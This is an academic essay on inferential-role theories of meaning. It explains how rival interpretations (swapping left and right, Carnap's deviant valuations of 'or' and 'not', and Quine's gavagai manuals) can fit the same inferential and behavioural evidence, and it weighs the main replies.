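# Inferential-Role Theories of Concepts and the Problem of Rival Interpretations That Fit the Same States

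## What inferential-role and coherence theories claim

Inferential-role theories are a family of views in the philosophy of language and mind, with names including inferentialism, inferential-role semantics and conceptual-role semantics. On these views, a concept gets its meaning from the inferences it takes part in, both those that would lead a person to apply it and those they would draw after applying it. The main opposing tradition starts with reference, the relation between a word and the thing it picks out, and explains how people use words by what the words refer to. According to Murzi and Steinberger's *Inferentialism* (2015), the two sides disagree about whether facts about reference explain facts about inference or the other way around.

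An example shows the main difficulty for the inferential view. Suppose a person has only these beliefs about left and right: the two are opposites; if A is to the left of B, then B is to the right of A; if A is to the right of B, then B is to the left of A; and if A is to the left of B and B is to the left of C, then A is to the left of C, and the same holds for "right". If we swap the two words everywhere, each belief either stays the same or becomes another belief the person already has, so the set of beliefs does not change. Someone who knew only these beliefs could work out that the words name opposite directions, but not which word names which direction.

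Mathematicians call a reshuffling of this kind an automorphism, which moves the nodes of a network around but preserves every relation among them. Adding a single belief can rule it out. If the person also believes that most people write with the right hand, the two words no longer have matching places in the web. But the stranger can use this difference to tell what the two words are about only by already knowing what "write" and "hand" are about, and those words are part of the web too. A web that allows no such reshuffling gives each concept its own role, but the claim that this role ties the concept to one thing in the world rather than another is a further step.

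### Content, role and interpretation

The content of a thought is what it is about, or what it represents as being the case. Chalmers (2021), in *Inferentialism, Australian-Style*, explains a belief's content by the condition under which it is true. For example, the belief that it is raining is true if and only if it is raining. Concepts are parts of thoughts, roughly as words are parts of sentences. An interpretation assigns contents to the states of a system, for instance objects to its names, properties to its predicates and truth conditions to its sentences.

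The inferential role of a sentence is the set of inferences in which it is a premise or conclusion. A word has an inferential role indirectly, through what it contributes to the sentences that contain it. *Conceptual Role Semantics*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of "vixen": a person who has the concept is ready to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". The slogan that meaning is use is too broad to serve as a theory, because hammers and the word "abracadabra" have uses but no meaning. Inferential-role theories therefore narrow it to use in inference.

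"Conceptual role" is usually a somewhat broader term, covering decision-making and sometimes perception as well. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes only the causal relations that bear on human dining. Similarly, a thought's conceptual role includes only the part of its causal role that mediates reasoning and choice. Block insists that a theorist must be able to describe this role without mentioning meaning, since otherwise the account would be circular. He asks what would make an arrow in some inner code express "if … then". Suppose the code contains "Felix is a cat → Felix is an animal". When "Felix is a cat" also appears, the system tends to write down "Felix is an animal". When "Felix is not an animal" appears, it tends to write down "Felix is not a cat". When the question arises whether Felix is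 an animal, it tends to start looking for "Felix is a cat". The arrow's meaning consists in tendencies like these, which hold other things being equal.

### Why anyone holds the view

Inferential-role theories are most convincing for logical words. Someone who accepts P and accepts Q may conclude "P and Q", and someone who accepts "P and Q" may conclude P and may conclude Q. These rules seem to capture the whole logical meaning of "and", and the word names no object in the world. In *The Logical Syntax of Language*, Carnap (1934) proposed choosing the postulates and rules of inference freely and letting that choice determine what the logical symbols mean. Logicians had usually given the symbols a meaning first and then asked which inferences were correct.

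Another argument, which goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, concerns names. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, and both refer to the planet Venus. A person who does not know this can believe that Hesperus is visible tonight and deny that Phosphorus is, without being irrational. If meaning were only reference, this person would be affirming and denying the same thing. But the two names play different roles in the person's inferences. From "That is the bright point in the west after sunset," the person infers "That is Hesperus" but not "That is Phosphorus." The argument shows that reference alone does not capture everything in a thought that matters to reasoning, but it does not show that inference could determine what a name refers to.

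Scientific vocabulary also supports inferential-role theories. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, observes that students of Newtonian mechanics do not learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" from definitions in outside terms, because no such definitions exist. They learn the words together, by solving problems with them. Defenders also object to theories on which a concept gets its content from whatever reliably causes it. A thermostat responds reliably to temperature but understands nothing about it. On this argument, having the concept of red also requires knowing that a red thing is coloured and is not blue.

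### From Carnap to Brandom

Chalmers treats Carnap's 1934 book as the founding work of twentieth-century inferentialism and describes Wilfrid Sellars's 1953 paper as largely a reply to it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Sellars more of the credit, for the first systematic version, and traces the idea behind it to Ludwig Wittgenstein. Gilbert Harman adopted Sellars's view in the 1970s and gave priority to the use of symbols in thought and calculation over their use in communication. Hartry Field made the view precise in 1977 by saying that two sentences A and B have the same conceptual role for a person exactly when P(A | C) = P(B | C) for every sentence C, where P(A | C) is the person's degree of belief in A given C. Block's 1986 paper combined an inner conceptual role with a separate account of reference. Robert Brandom, whose major book came out in 1994, extended inferentialism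 to all of language and denied that words have representational content beyond their place in inference.

Applied to the beliefs about left and right, Field's definition correctly counts "A is to the left of B" and "A is to the right of B" as different in role, because given the first sentence, the first has probability 1 and the second has probability 0. Yet if the person's degrees of belief are as symmetrical as the beliefs themselves, exchanging the words "left" and "right" leaves the whole pattern of probabilities unchanged. The probabilities therefore establish that the two words differ in role, but not which word means left and which means right.

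### The choices that divide inferentialists

Block calls the view a framework for a theory rather than a theory, and its defenders disagree about nearly every detail. Several of these disagreements affect whether the left-and-right example counts against the view.

Inferentialists disagree about whether inferential role is enough to determine content. Pure inferentialists hold that it is. Rapaport, in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics*, defends a position of this sort, on which the meaning of an expression is its role in the complete system of expressions. This is the plainest form of the conceptual web account, with no source of meaning outside the web. Impure inferentialists let something else contribute. They might, for example, hold that words for sensations have a meaning of their own and that other words get their meaning from their links to those words and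 to one another. Carnap's later account of science has this structure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Syntax of Language*, he took observational terms to have a complete interpretation of their own, while theoretical terms got only a partial one, from the inferences that connect them with one another and with observational terms. Chalmers and others now defend two-tiered theories, on which some contents are fixed without inference and the rest are built on those.

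Another choice is how far a role extends. A short-armed role includes only relations among a person's inner states. A long-armed role also includes relations to the things the person perceives and acts on. Harman favors long-armed roles. In the paper that opens the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, he argues that functional role involves relations to things in the world, including past and future things, and that conceptual role was understood this way from the start. Block, who coined the two labels, prefers short-armed roles plus a separate theory of reference because of Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment. Twin Earth is an imagined planet where the liquid in the lakes looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up, XYZ. A person on Earth and their exact duplicate on Twin Earth have the same short-armed role for "water",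 but they use the word to refer to different liquids. Harman can say that their long-armed roles differ. Block replies that whatever Harman adds to the short-armed role will turn out to be an ordinary theory of reference, so the two positions may differ only verbally.

That reply seems right as far as it goes. Using long-armed roles to defend inferentialism against rival interpretations brings in relations between concepts and things. The defense may well work, but it gives up the claim that relations among concepts are sufficient.

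Inferentialists also differ over which inferences count. Holists count all of them. Murzi and Steinberger find this incredible as an account of understanding, because it would make a person's grasp of the set-theoretic term "measurable cardinal" depend on seeing that if Puck is a cat then Puck is an animal. Holism also makes it hard for two people with different beliefs to share a concept, an objection that Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore have pressed. Block is prepared to accept this and to replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity. Molecularists such as Michael Dummett count only a privileged few inferences, so that meanings depend on one another in small clusters, like the colour words or "mother of", "father of" and "child of".

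The usual candidates for privilege are the analytic inferences, which hold in virtue of meaning alone, like the step from "bachelor" to "unmarried". Block points out that keeping only these excludes the step from "cat" to "can probably purr", because it reports a fact about cats and not about the word. Once all such steps are gone, what remains for "cat" is the same as what remains for "dog". Block argues that restoring the fact that nothing is both a cat and a dog would at best distinguish the two words within one person's vocabulary, and would give no way to match one person's "cat" with another's. His example is the published case most similar to left and right. It suggests that the fewer inferences a molecularist privileges, the easier it is for two people to share a meaning, but the more likely it is that two concepts in the same web will have interchangeable places.

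A descriptive inferentialist bases meaning on the inferences that people make or are disposed to make, a normative one on the inferences that they ought to make. A problem for the descriptive view is that actual reasoning includes the gambler's fallacy, which few would want to build into the meaning of "probability". A problem for the normative view is that ideal reasoning can be far beyond what a person could do. Harman calculates that updating degrees of belief on thirty pieces of evidence would require a billion conditional probabilities. Block also reports a puzzle of Saul Kripke's. One person means addition by "+" and mistakenly answers 5 to the sum 57 + 65. Another means a function that agrees with addition everywhere except that its value for those two numbers is 5, and so answers correctly. Their answers could be the same, and some philosophers think that all their dispositions could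 be too. Normativists conclude that only a standard of correctness could distinguish the two, but they then have to explain what makes one standard the person's own.

The last choice is whether contents are inferential roles or whether inferential roles determine contents of a more familiar kind, such as truth conditions. Carnap's book leans toward the first view, since it defines the content of a set of sentences as the set of non-valid sentences that follow from it. Chalmers takes the second view, and he notes that it must explain how inference, which relates mental states to one another, can determine truth conditions, which relate mental states to the world. Identifying contents with roles avoids this problem, because there is then no separate fact about reference for the roles to determine. But if a role is just a position in a pattern, "left" and "right" occupy the same position and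 should therefore have the same content, which is strange because they are opposites.

### Coherence as a theory of content

Coherence theories of content belong to the same family. They hold that a state gets its content from its place in a coherent whole, where coherence covers consistency, explanation, evidence and sensible action. This makes them holistic, and they usually have a normative side, since reasoners aim at coherence. On Harman's account, for example, people who reason try, among other things, to increase the explanatory coherence of their beliefs, and logical words get their content from their part in that activity. The philosophers whom Chalmers calls interpretivists, including Donald Davidson and David Lewis, take a similar approach from outside the thinker. They ask which assignment of contents would make the best sense of a person's behaviour as a whole.

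Coherence theories of content are distinct from the coherence theory of truth, according to which a belief is true if it belongs to a suitably coherent set of beliefs. The phlogiston theory of combustion illustrates the difference. Eighteenth-century chemists had a connected body of beliefs about phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and Block argues that a modern reader can understand their vocabulary only by learning something close to the roles it had for them. The place of these beliefs among the chemists' other beliefs can explain what they meant, but a coherence theorist about content can still accept that they were false, because burning wood gives off no such substance.

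### When two interpretations fit equally well

Both kinds of theory face a difficulty that can be stated generally. Let I and J be two interpretations that give different contents to at least some of a system's states, and let L be a list of constraints that an interpretation may or may not satisfy. I and J are indiscernible relative to L if they satisfy exactly the same constraints on L. A theory of content supplies such a list, since it has to specify what makes an interpretation right. If two different interpretations both satisfy every constraint on the list, the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

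If the list consists of the inferences about left and right, two interpretations fit it, the ordinary one and its mirror image. If a web contained ten independent pairs of this kind, each pair could be swapped or left alone, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 interpretations would fit. Requiring that the person also tends to apply "left" to things on their left reduces the original two interpretations to one. Adding constraints can rule out interpretations but cannot introduce new ones. So an inferentialist faced with a rival interpretation can lengthen the list, argue that the two interpretations do not really differ in content, or accept that there is no fact about which is correct. Chalmers thinks the problem is widespread when inferentialists try to account for all content at once. He argues that it is easy to permute the contents of many representations while preserving their inferential role.

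An interpretation's fit therefore depends on which constraints are on the list, and philosophers have drawn on three main kinds. Valid inferences are the least demanding, requiring only that an interpretation make the accepted rules truth-preserving, so that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Observable dispositions are what a speaker would say or do in given circumstances, including circumstances that never arise. Causal organisation is the pattern in which inner states cause one another, including what would happen if one of them were changed from outside. The lists overlap, but matching on one does not guarantee matching on another, since two systems can give the same answers to every question through different internal steps. A richer list also does not automatically include relations to the world, because a description of causal organisation that covers only what happens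 inside the body is still short-armed. Valid inferences are most likely to be enough for the logical connectives.

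## Whether rules of inference fix the meanings of "and", "or" and "not"

Connectives are words that make longer sentences out of shorter ones, and logicians can state their rules in a few lines. In natural deduction, a style of formal proof from the 1930s, each connective has introduction rules for inferring a sentence that contains it and elimination rules for reasoning from such a sentence.

| Connective | Introduction | Elimination |
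| --- | --- | --- |
| "and" | From A and B together, infer "A and B". | From "A and B", infer A; also infer B. |
| "or" | From A, infer "A or B"; from B, infer the same. | From "A or B", infer any sentence that follows both from A and from B. |
| "not" | If A leads to a contradiction, infer "not A". | From A and "not A" together, infer anything. |

Classical logic also allows the step from "not not A" to A.

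In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior published a counterexample to the idea that any set of inference rules gives a connective a meaning. He invented a connective, "tonk", with the introduction rule of "or" and an elimination rule of "and". The first rule allows us to infer "A tonk B" from A, and the second allows us to infer B from "A tonk B". Together they allow us to infer any sentence from any other. For example, someone who accepts that snow is white can infer "Snow is white tonk the moon is made of cheese", and from that infer that the moon is made of cheese.

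Most inferentialists replied by restricting which rules can give a word its meaning. Nuel Belnap proposed in 1962 that rules for a new word should not allow new inferences among sentences that lack the word, which tonk's rules do. He also wanted the rules to characterize the word uniquely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sentence Connectives in Formal Logic* explains that, under this condition, if a second connective had the same rules, swapping one for the other would make no difference to what follows from what. Tonk passes this test, but only because its rules make everything follow from everything. A few philosophers impose no restriction. Jared Warren, whose view Brîncuş (2024) discusses in *Inferential Quantification and the ω-Rule*, holds that any rules people can use for an expression can constitute its meaning.

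The rules for "and", "or" and "not" meet both of Belnap's conditions. The trouble with them is different, and Carnap found it.

### Carnap's deviant valuations

In 1934, Carnap proposed that the choice of rules determines what logical symbols mean. In *Formalization of Logic* (1943), he showed that the standard rules do not fix all of those meanings.

A valuation labels every sentence of a language true or false, and it need not obey the usual truth tables. It fits the rules of inference if no provable argument has premises it labels true and a conclusion it labels false. Carnap asked whether every valuation that fits the rules also obeys the truth tables.

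The rules of inference for "and" allow only its usual truth table. If a valuation made "A and B" true but either conjunct false, the elimination rule would lead from a truth to a falsehood. If it made both conjuncts true but "A and B" false, the introduction rule would do the same. The direction of inference also distinguishes "and" from "or", because A follows from "A and B" but not from "A or B". A logic gate has no such direction built in, so the same gate can count as computing either one.

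For "or" and "not" the answer is no, and two valuations show it. The all-true valuation makes every sentence true. It fits any rules whatever, tonk's included, because it supplies no false conclusion for an argument to end in. The theorem valuation makes a sentence true exactly when it is a theorem, that is, provable from no premises. This fits too, since whatever follows from theorems is itself a theorem. Let A be a simple sentence such as "It is raining", which logic can neither prove nor refute:

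| Valuation | A | not A | A or not A | A and not A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, A true | true | false | true | false |
| Ordinary, A false | false | true | true | false |
| All-true | true | true | true | true |
| Theorem | false | false | true | false |

On the theorem valuation, "A or not A" is true although both its parts are false. If B is another simple sentence, "A or B" also has two false parts, but it is false. So "or" has no truth table on this valuation, because the truth values of the parts no longer settle the truth value of the whole. Brîncuș stresses in *Provability and Satisfiability* that Carnap understood the result this way.

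Raatikainen (2008), in *On rules of inference and the meanings of logical constants*, notes that the rules guarantee that "A or B" is true whenever at least one part is true. They do not guarantee that it is false when both parts are false, that a sentence and its negation are never both true, or that they are never both false. Yet the same rules are complete, meaning that they prove every classically valid argument. This is possible because adding the deviant valuations to the ordinary ones does not change which arguments are valid.

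Valuations of this kind can be built from a collection of ordinary valuations by counting a sentence as true if every valuation in the collection makes it true. The result always fits the rules, because if the premises of a valid argument are true on every valuation in the collection, so is the conclusion. The collection of all ordinary valuations gives the theorem valuation, and the empty collection gives the all-true valuation.

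The recipe also produces more ordinary cases. Suppose Ana knows that her keys are either in the kitchen or in the car, but doesn't know which. If we count a sentence as true when her evidence establishes it and as false otherwise, then "The keys are in the kitchen or the keys are in the car" is true even though both its parts are false. "And" keeps its usual truth table, because her evidence establishes "A and B" exactly when it establishes both A and B.

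The number of deviant valuations that fit the rules grows quickly as simple sentences are added to the language. With one simple sentence, exactly the four valuations in the table fit. With two, there are four ordinary valuations and 2⁴ = 16 collections of them, so 16 valuations fit and 12 of these are deviant. With three, there are eight ordinary valuations, so 2⁸ = 256 fit and 248 are deviant.

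### Who has to worry

Carnap's result challenges the view that inferential roles determine truth conditions. Murzi and Topey (2021) defend this view in *Categoricity by convention* and call it moderate inferentialism. The result does not challenge the view that meanings are inferential roles. It also does not show that anything is wrong with classical logic, as Alonzo Church said in his review of Carnap's book and Koslow agrees in *Carnap's Problem*.

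Raatikainen argues that we can't get the truth conditions just by saying that "A is false" means no more than "not A", because we would still need the principle that nothing is both true and false. That principle contains "not", so a deviant reading of "not" reinterprets the principle as well.

Haze (2018), in *A Note on Carnap's Result and the Connectives*, is more optimistic about the rules. Haze starts from a set that contains, for every simple sentence, either that sentence or its negation but never both. "A or B" follows from such a set exactly when A follows or B follows, and "not A" follows exactly when A does not. The proof rules therefore reproduce the truth tables, with "follows from the set" in place of "is true". Haze concedes that for "not" the rules need help from the starting set. I think they need a lot of help, since such a set describes a single ordinary valuation, and the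 deviant valuations come from combining several ordinary ones or none.

### Several conclusions, and denial

Carnap's own remedy was to let an argument have several conclusions at once. Such an argument is valid if, whenever all the premises are true, at least one conclusion is true. D. J. Shoesmith and Timothy Smiley worked out the logic of these arguments in a 1978 book. The new format can express what the old one could not:

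- From "A or B", conclude A, B. This excludes any valuation on which "A or B" is true and both parts are false.
- From A and "not A", conclude nothing. An empty list contains no true conclusion, so the premises can never both be true, and the all-true valuation is out.
- From no premises, conclude A, "not A". At least one of them must be true, which the theorem valuation violates.

Church called Carnap's remedy "a concealed use of semantics". People do not ordinarily argue to a list of conclusions, and the obvious way to explain such a list is to say that the first is true or the second is true, which already uses "or". Ana accepts that the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and she is right not to accept either alternative. The rule for "or" therefore misdescribes what reasoners accept. It describes truth correctly, but only if truth already behaves in the ordinary way. Greg Restall has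 proposed a reading closer to practice, which relies on denial as well as assertion: the rule forbids asserting the premises while denying every conclusion.

Smiley (1996) and Ian Rumfitt (2000) added denial to the logic, in a view called bilateralism. Sentences carry a sign, + for assertion and − for denial, roughly like answering a question with yes or no. Asserting a sentence is correct if it is true, and denying it is correct if it is false. Valid rules preserve correctness. The rule from +(not A) to −A therefore excludes the all-true valuation, on which it would lead from a correct assertion to an incorrect denial. The rule from −A and −B to −(A or B) excludes the theorem valuation, on which "It is raining" and "It is not raining" are both false but their disjunction is true, so denying each is correct but denying the disjunction is not.

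Critics usually suspect that the minus sign is just another way of writing "not". Defenders answer that a community could say yes and no to questions without a word for negation, and Brîncuș finds this plausible. Julien Murzi and Ole Hjortland raised a more serious worry about the standard of correctness. They asked what entitles the bilateralist to exclude a deviant assignment on which every assertion and every denial is correct. Ana's case suggests a less extreme rival. Suppose that denying a sentence is correct only when the evidence settles that it is false. Both rules then preserve correctness, and "The keys are in the kitchen or the car" can still count as true when neither alternative does. Luca Incurvati and Peter Smith reply to Murzi and Hjortland that the norms for assertion and denial are part of the practice from which bilateralism starts, and so are not open to reinterpretation.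 That describes the view fairly, but it means that the bilateralist assumes the link between denial and falsity.

### Asking more of a valid rule

James Garson kept the ordinary rules and asked what it takes for them to be valid. Logicians write an argument from premises Γ to a conclusion D as a sequent, Γ ⊢ D. A valuation satisfies the sequent if at least one premise is false or D is true. Some rules lead from sequents to a further sequent. The elimination rule for "or", for example, leads from ⊢ A or B, A ⊢ D and B ⊢ D to ⊢ D. There are two ways to define validity for such a rule, relative to a set V of valuations:

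- The rule is locally valid if every valuation in V that satisfies the input sequents also satisfies the output sequent.
- The rule is globally valid if, whenever all the valuations in V satisfy the input sequents, all of them satisfy the output sequent.

Garson proved in 2013 that the classical rules are locally valid only over valuations that obey the classical truth tables. For "or", suppose A and B are both false, and let D be any false sentence. The valuation satisfies A ⊢ D and B ⊢ D, since their premises are false. If "A or B" were true, D would also be true by the elimination rule. But D is false, so "A or B" is false too. For "not", if A is false, the valuation satisfies both A ⊢ D and A ⊢ not D, so "not A" is true by the introduction rule.

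Global validity does not have this effect. Adding the theorem valuation to the set of all ordinary valuations does not change which sequents every member satisfies, so the rules remain globally valid. Garson showed that global validity gives the connectives the meanings they have in intuitionistic logic, which does not accept "A or not A" in general.

Garson's proof assumes that at least one sentence is false, so it does not exclude the valuation that makes every sentence true. Murzi and Topey exclude it by treating the sign for absurdity as a punctuation mark that shows reasoning has reached a dead end. A and "not A" then lead to an empty conclusion, as in Carnap's remedy, but without allowing an argument more than one conclusion. This treatment also answers one of Garson's reasons for preferring global validity. Under local validity, the rules for "if" fix its classical truth table but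 cannot prove every classical truth whose only connective is "if". With the dead-end mark, the classical form of proof by contradiction can be stated without "not", so it can supply the missing proofs.

Murzi and Topey argue that local validity captures a fact about use, namely that people accept some arguments on condition that they accept others. Brîncuș objects that the sequents in Garson's proof need not stand for inferences. For example, the valuation based on Ana's evidence satisfies the step from "The keys are in the kitchen" to "The moon is made of cheese" simply because it makes the premise false. If a sequent has to record a real derivation, then whatever follows from each of A and B also follows from "A or B", and this deviant valuation breaks no rule.

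Brîncuș's requirement seems too strict as an account of reasoning by cases. Ana might reason that if the keys are in the kitchen she will be late, and that if they are in the car she will also be late, but neither step follows by logic alone. But counting every step she accepts does not make Garson's proof work, because she does not accept the step from the claim about the kitchen to the claim about the moon. Local validity rules out the deviant valuation by including arguments that nobody is disposed to accept.

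### Restricting the interpretations in advance

Bonnay and Westerståhl (2016), in *Compositionality Solves Carnap's Problem*, follow Church's advice to use semantic principles openly. They assume that at least one sentence is false and that the language is compositional, meaning that the value of a complex expression depends only on the values of its parts and how they combine. If the values of sentences are truth values, compositionality rules out every deviant valuation except the one that makes every sentence true, and the assumption of a false sentence rules out that one. For example, suppose A and B are both false. By compositionality, "A or B" has the same value as "A or A". A follows from "A or A", so "A or A" must be false, and so must "A or B".

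They defend compositionality on the grounds that people could hardly learn a language with indefinitely many sentences without it. Murzi and Topey object that a moderate inferentialist has to derive such principles from inferential practice. Brîncuș adds that, for the connectives, compositionality amounts to the requirement that they have truth tables.

The result also depends heavily on what the values of sentences are. Bonnay and Westerståhl also consider values that are sets of possible worlds, or ways things could be. The connectives again get their expected meanings, with "or" combining two sets and "not" taking everything outside a set. Yet Ana could apply these operations to the worlds that her evidence leaves open, and call a sentence true only if it holds in all of them. Her language would be compositional, and "The keys are in the kitchen or the car" would be true without either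 part being true. To exclude this, we have to add that truth means truth at the actual world, whatever the evidence.

A normative inferentialist could treat as part of use the standard that whoever says the keys are in the kitchen is right or wrong depending on where the keys are. A descriptive inferentialist can appeal only to the inferences Ana is disposed to make, and those fit both standards.

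### The dispute over "all" and "some"

The meanings of the quantifiers "all" and "some" are harder to fix. Bonnay and Westerståhl show that even when the meanings of the connectives are fixed, the rules allow "all" to range over only part of the domain (the collection of things the language is about), as long as that part contains everything that has a name. One can still infer from "Everything is F" that any named thing is F, and the things outside the range can't make this inference fail because they have no names.

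Bonnay and Westerståhl's solution is to require that logical words be neutral between objects, so that no permutation of the domain changes what "all" means. If the range of "all" left out an object, swapping that object with one in the range would change the range, so the range has to be the whole domain. For names and predicates, permutations create rival interpretations instead of removing them. Bonnay and Westerståhl accept that nobody could discover this neutrality from inferential practice.

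In *Carnap's Problem, Definability and Compositionality*, Del Valle-Inclan (2024) argues that the solution fails, partly because a language may be unable to define some subsets of its domain, and proposes a modified version. In one counterexample, every predicate in the language applies to everything or to nothing. "Everything is F" and "Something is F" then always have the same truth value, so one can read "all" as meaning some. In *What Is Carnap's Problem and How Can We Solve It?*, Murzi and Topey deny that this interpretation is deviant, because every sentence keeps its standard truth value. That reason seems insufficient if the question is what "all" means, since all and some are different contents even when swapping them changes no sentence's truth value.

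Murzi and Topey's own account can handle the example better than that reply does. They hold that people follow the quantifier rules in an open-ended way, ready to apply them to any new vocabulary. If the language gains a predicate that is true of only some things, the elimination rule fails when "all" is read as "some". Following the rules in this way also excludes a restricted range for "all". Suppose an object outside that range is named c. Then "Everything is distinct from c" is true, but the elimination rule yields "c is distinct from c", which is false.

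Brîncuş thinks that a deviant reading of Carnap's survives even this. On this reading, "Everything is F" means that every object in the domain is F and a particular object b is G. The elimination rule holds, and so does the introduction rule if b is in fact G. Murzi and Topey answer that requiring b to be G rules out, without justification, the situations in which it is not. In those situations the introduction rule fails, because every object can be F while "Everything is F" is false. Their answer looks correct, and even if we exclude those situations, the deviant reading never differs in truth value from the ordinary one.

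Brîncuş's preferred remedy is the ω-rule, which allows us to infer "Everything is F" from the infinitely many premises "a is F", "b is F" and so on, one for each name. Church doubted that anyone could follow such a rule, but Warren has described a case in which someone might. An imaginary computer checks whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and signals only if it finds a counterexample. It spends half a minute on the first number, a quarter of a minute on the next, and so on. If a minute passes without a signal, an observer could accept every instance and infer the general claim.

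Open-endedness requires languages with a name for every object, though it doesn't require infinite reasoning. Hartry Field objected that an earlier argument of this type, by Vann McGee, relies on some future ability to fix reference, and that "future magic is no less mysterious than present magic". Murzi and Topey reply that the languages only have to exist as abstract objects, and nobody has to be able to speak them. The dispositions depend on the form of sentences, so they cover new names, much as a mirror is disposed to shatter on Mars even if no one can take it there. This makes it credible that people have the dispositions, but it doesn't explain why a correct interpretation must keep their inferences truth-preserving in languages they could never speak. An inferentialist who wants use alone to settle the meaning of "all" still has to explain that.

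## Translating an unknown language: Quine's rabbit example

Unlike "all" and "or", words like "rabbit" are used in response to things people can see. A theory of meaning can therefore take into account what speakers would say in any surroundings, as well as which inferences they accept. In *Word and Object* (1960), the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine argued that even together, all these dispositions to speak and infer do not determine what such words refer to.

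Quine imagines a linguist learning the language of a people whom no outsider has met, with no interpreter and no related language to help. A rabbit runs by, a speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist writes down "Rabbit" as a tentative translation. Waiting for more remarks would be a poor test of it. If the language also has sentences meaning "Animal" and "White", a speaker who sees a white rabbit may volunteer only one of the three, and the linguist would not learn that the other two also apply. So the linguist asks "Gavagai?" in many situations and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. The linguist also has to guess which words mean yes and no. Quine suggests repeating people's remarks back to them, since they will usually agree with what they have just said.

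Quine defines the stimulus meaning of a sentence as the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt dissent. He uses stimulations, such as patterns of light on the eye, rather than rabbits, because a good fake rabbit would prompt assent too. He treats the claim that "Gavagai" and "Rabbit" have roughly the same stimulus meaning as an ordinary hypothesis that the linguist could get right or wrong.

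### One conversation under two manuals

The difficulty begins when the linguist moves from the sentence to the word. "Gavagai" might be true of rabbits, of undetached rabbit parts (such as ears and feet that are still attached), or of rabbit stages (brief slices of a rabbit's life). Whenever one of these is in view, so are the other two, so all three readings predict assent in the same scenes. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part and a stage of it.

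The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, or whether there is more than one. But those questions require words for "same" and "another" and a way to form plurals, and the linguist has to guess at their translations as well. Suppose the language has the expressions "emba" and "oru" and the plural ending "-il", and two linguists have written these manuals:

| Expression | Manual A | Manual B |
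| --- | --- | --- |
| gavagai | rabbit | undetached rabbit part |
| emba | is the same one as | belongs to the same animal as |
| oru | is another one than | belongs to another animal than |
| -il | more than one | from more than one animal |

A rabbit is sitting in the grass. The linguist points to its ear and then to its foot, and asks whether this gavagai is emba that one. The speaker assents. The speaker has agreed that it is the same rabbit, according to manual A, or that the ear and the foot belong to the same animal, according to manual B. The linguist asks "Gavagail?" and the speaker dissents, either because there is only one rabbit (A) or because all the parts in view come from one animal (B). Then a second rabbit arrives. The linguist points to each in turn and asks whether this gavagai is oru that one. The speaker assents, and now also assents to "Gavagail?"

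Every answer is correct under both manuals. Manual B would have failed at the first question if it had used A's entries for the other three expressions, because an ear and a foot are not the same part. A manual for rabbit stages needs similar changes. Quine suggests translating the expression for "are the same" as "are stages of the same animal".

### What the example supports

Quine made three claims that are easy to confuse:

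- Evidence underdetermines theory. More than one theory of the world could fit every possible observation. Quine did not conclude that there are no facts about molecules, because he thought people judge what is true from within the best theory they have.
- Translation is indeterminate. Two manuals could fit everything speakers are disposed to say and still translate the same sentence by two English sentences that are in no way equivalent.
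- Reference is inscrutable. Two manuals could agree on when each whole sentence is true and disagree about what the words in it refer to.

The rabbit example supports the inscrutability of reference. "A rabbit is there" and "An undetached rabbit part is there" are true in the same circumstances, so the two manuals differ on what the native word refers to but not on when the whole sentence is true. Quine argued for the indeterminacy of translation using sentences far removed from observation, such as "Neutrinos lack mass". He gave no pair of complete rival manuals, because constructing one would mean doing all the work of translation twice. Instead, he inferred that rivals must exist from the fact that a linguist can check so few sentences directly. This inference makes the claim plausible, but it does not give readers rival manuals to examine, as the rabbit example does.

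Quine held that the linguist can't find out which kind of thing "gavagai" refers to because there is no fact to find. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* traces this to his physicalism, the view that if the physical facts don't settle a question, there is no fact to settle. Physical facts do settle questions about temperature, because the motion of molecules fixes the temperature. For meaning, Quine took the relevant physical facts to be dispositions to speak, and those fit both manuals. If these dispositions leave some questions about sameness of meaning unanswered, he wrote in a passage quoted in *Quine’s indeterminacies* (2013), "so much the worse for the terminology of meaning and likeness of meaning". He agreed that a working linguist will choose "rabbit", on the principle that conspicuous whole objects are more likely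 to have short names, but he denied that this principle is a law about how people speak.

Physicalism alone doesn't justify considering only speech, since brains are physical too. Quine granted that a bilingual person might have a pairing of the two languages' sentences built into their nerves. He answered that another bilingual could have a conflicting pairing and still use each language in exactly the same way. The two would then differ physically, so there would be a fact about how each translates. But that fact would only link "gavagai" to the English word "rabbit", which is another relation inside the web, and Quine's question applies to "rabbit" as well.

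### Evans and the brown rabbit with a white foot

The British philosopher Gareth Evans replied in "Identity and Predication" (1975) that the rival readings break down when speakers combine words. Williams (2007), in *Gavagai again*, sets out Evans's argument about adjectives as a choice between three options, all of them bad. Suppose the speaker sees a brown rabbit with one white foot and, as we would expect, dissents from "There is a white gavagai". Under manual B, the sentence is true if some undetached rabbit part is white, so everything depends on what the word for "white" applies to:

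- If it applies to white things, it applies to the foot. The sentence is then true, and the speaker was wrong to dissent.
- If it applies only to parts of white rabbits, the brown rabbit causes no trouble, but "There is a white house" is now false in front of a white house.
- If it applies to parts of any white thing, the house is white again. But the foot is a white thing, so its parts are white rabbit parts, and the sentence about the rabbit is true again.

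Williams repairs manual B by making the noun determine how much of a part's surroundings matter. With "rabbit", a part counts as white if the whole rabbit it belongs to is white on the outside, and with "foot", it counts as white if the whole foot is. The same bit of fur can therefore count as white as part of a foot but not as part of a rabbit. This gives the right answers for the rabbit and the house, but it makes the meaning of nearly every adjective depend on context.

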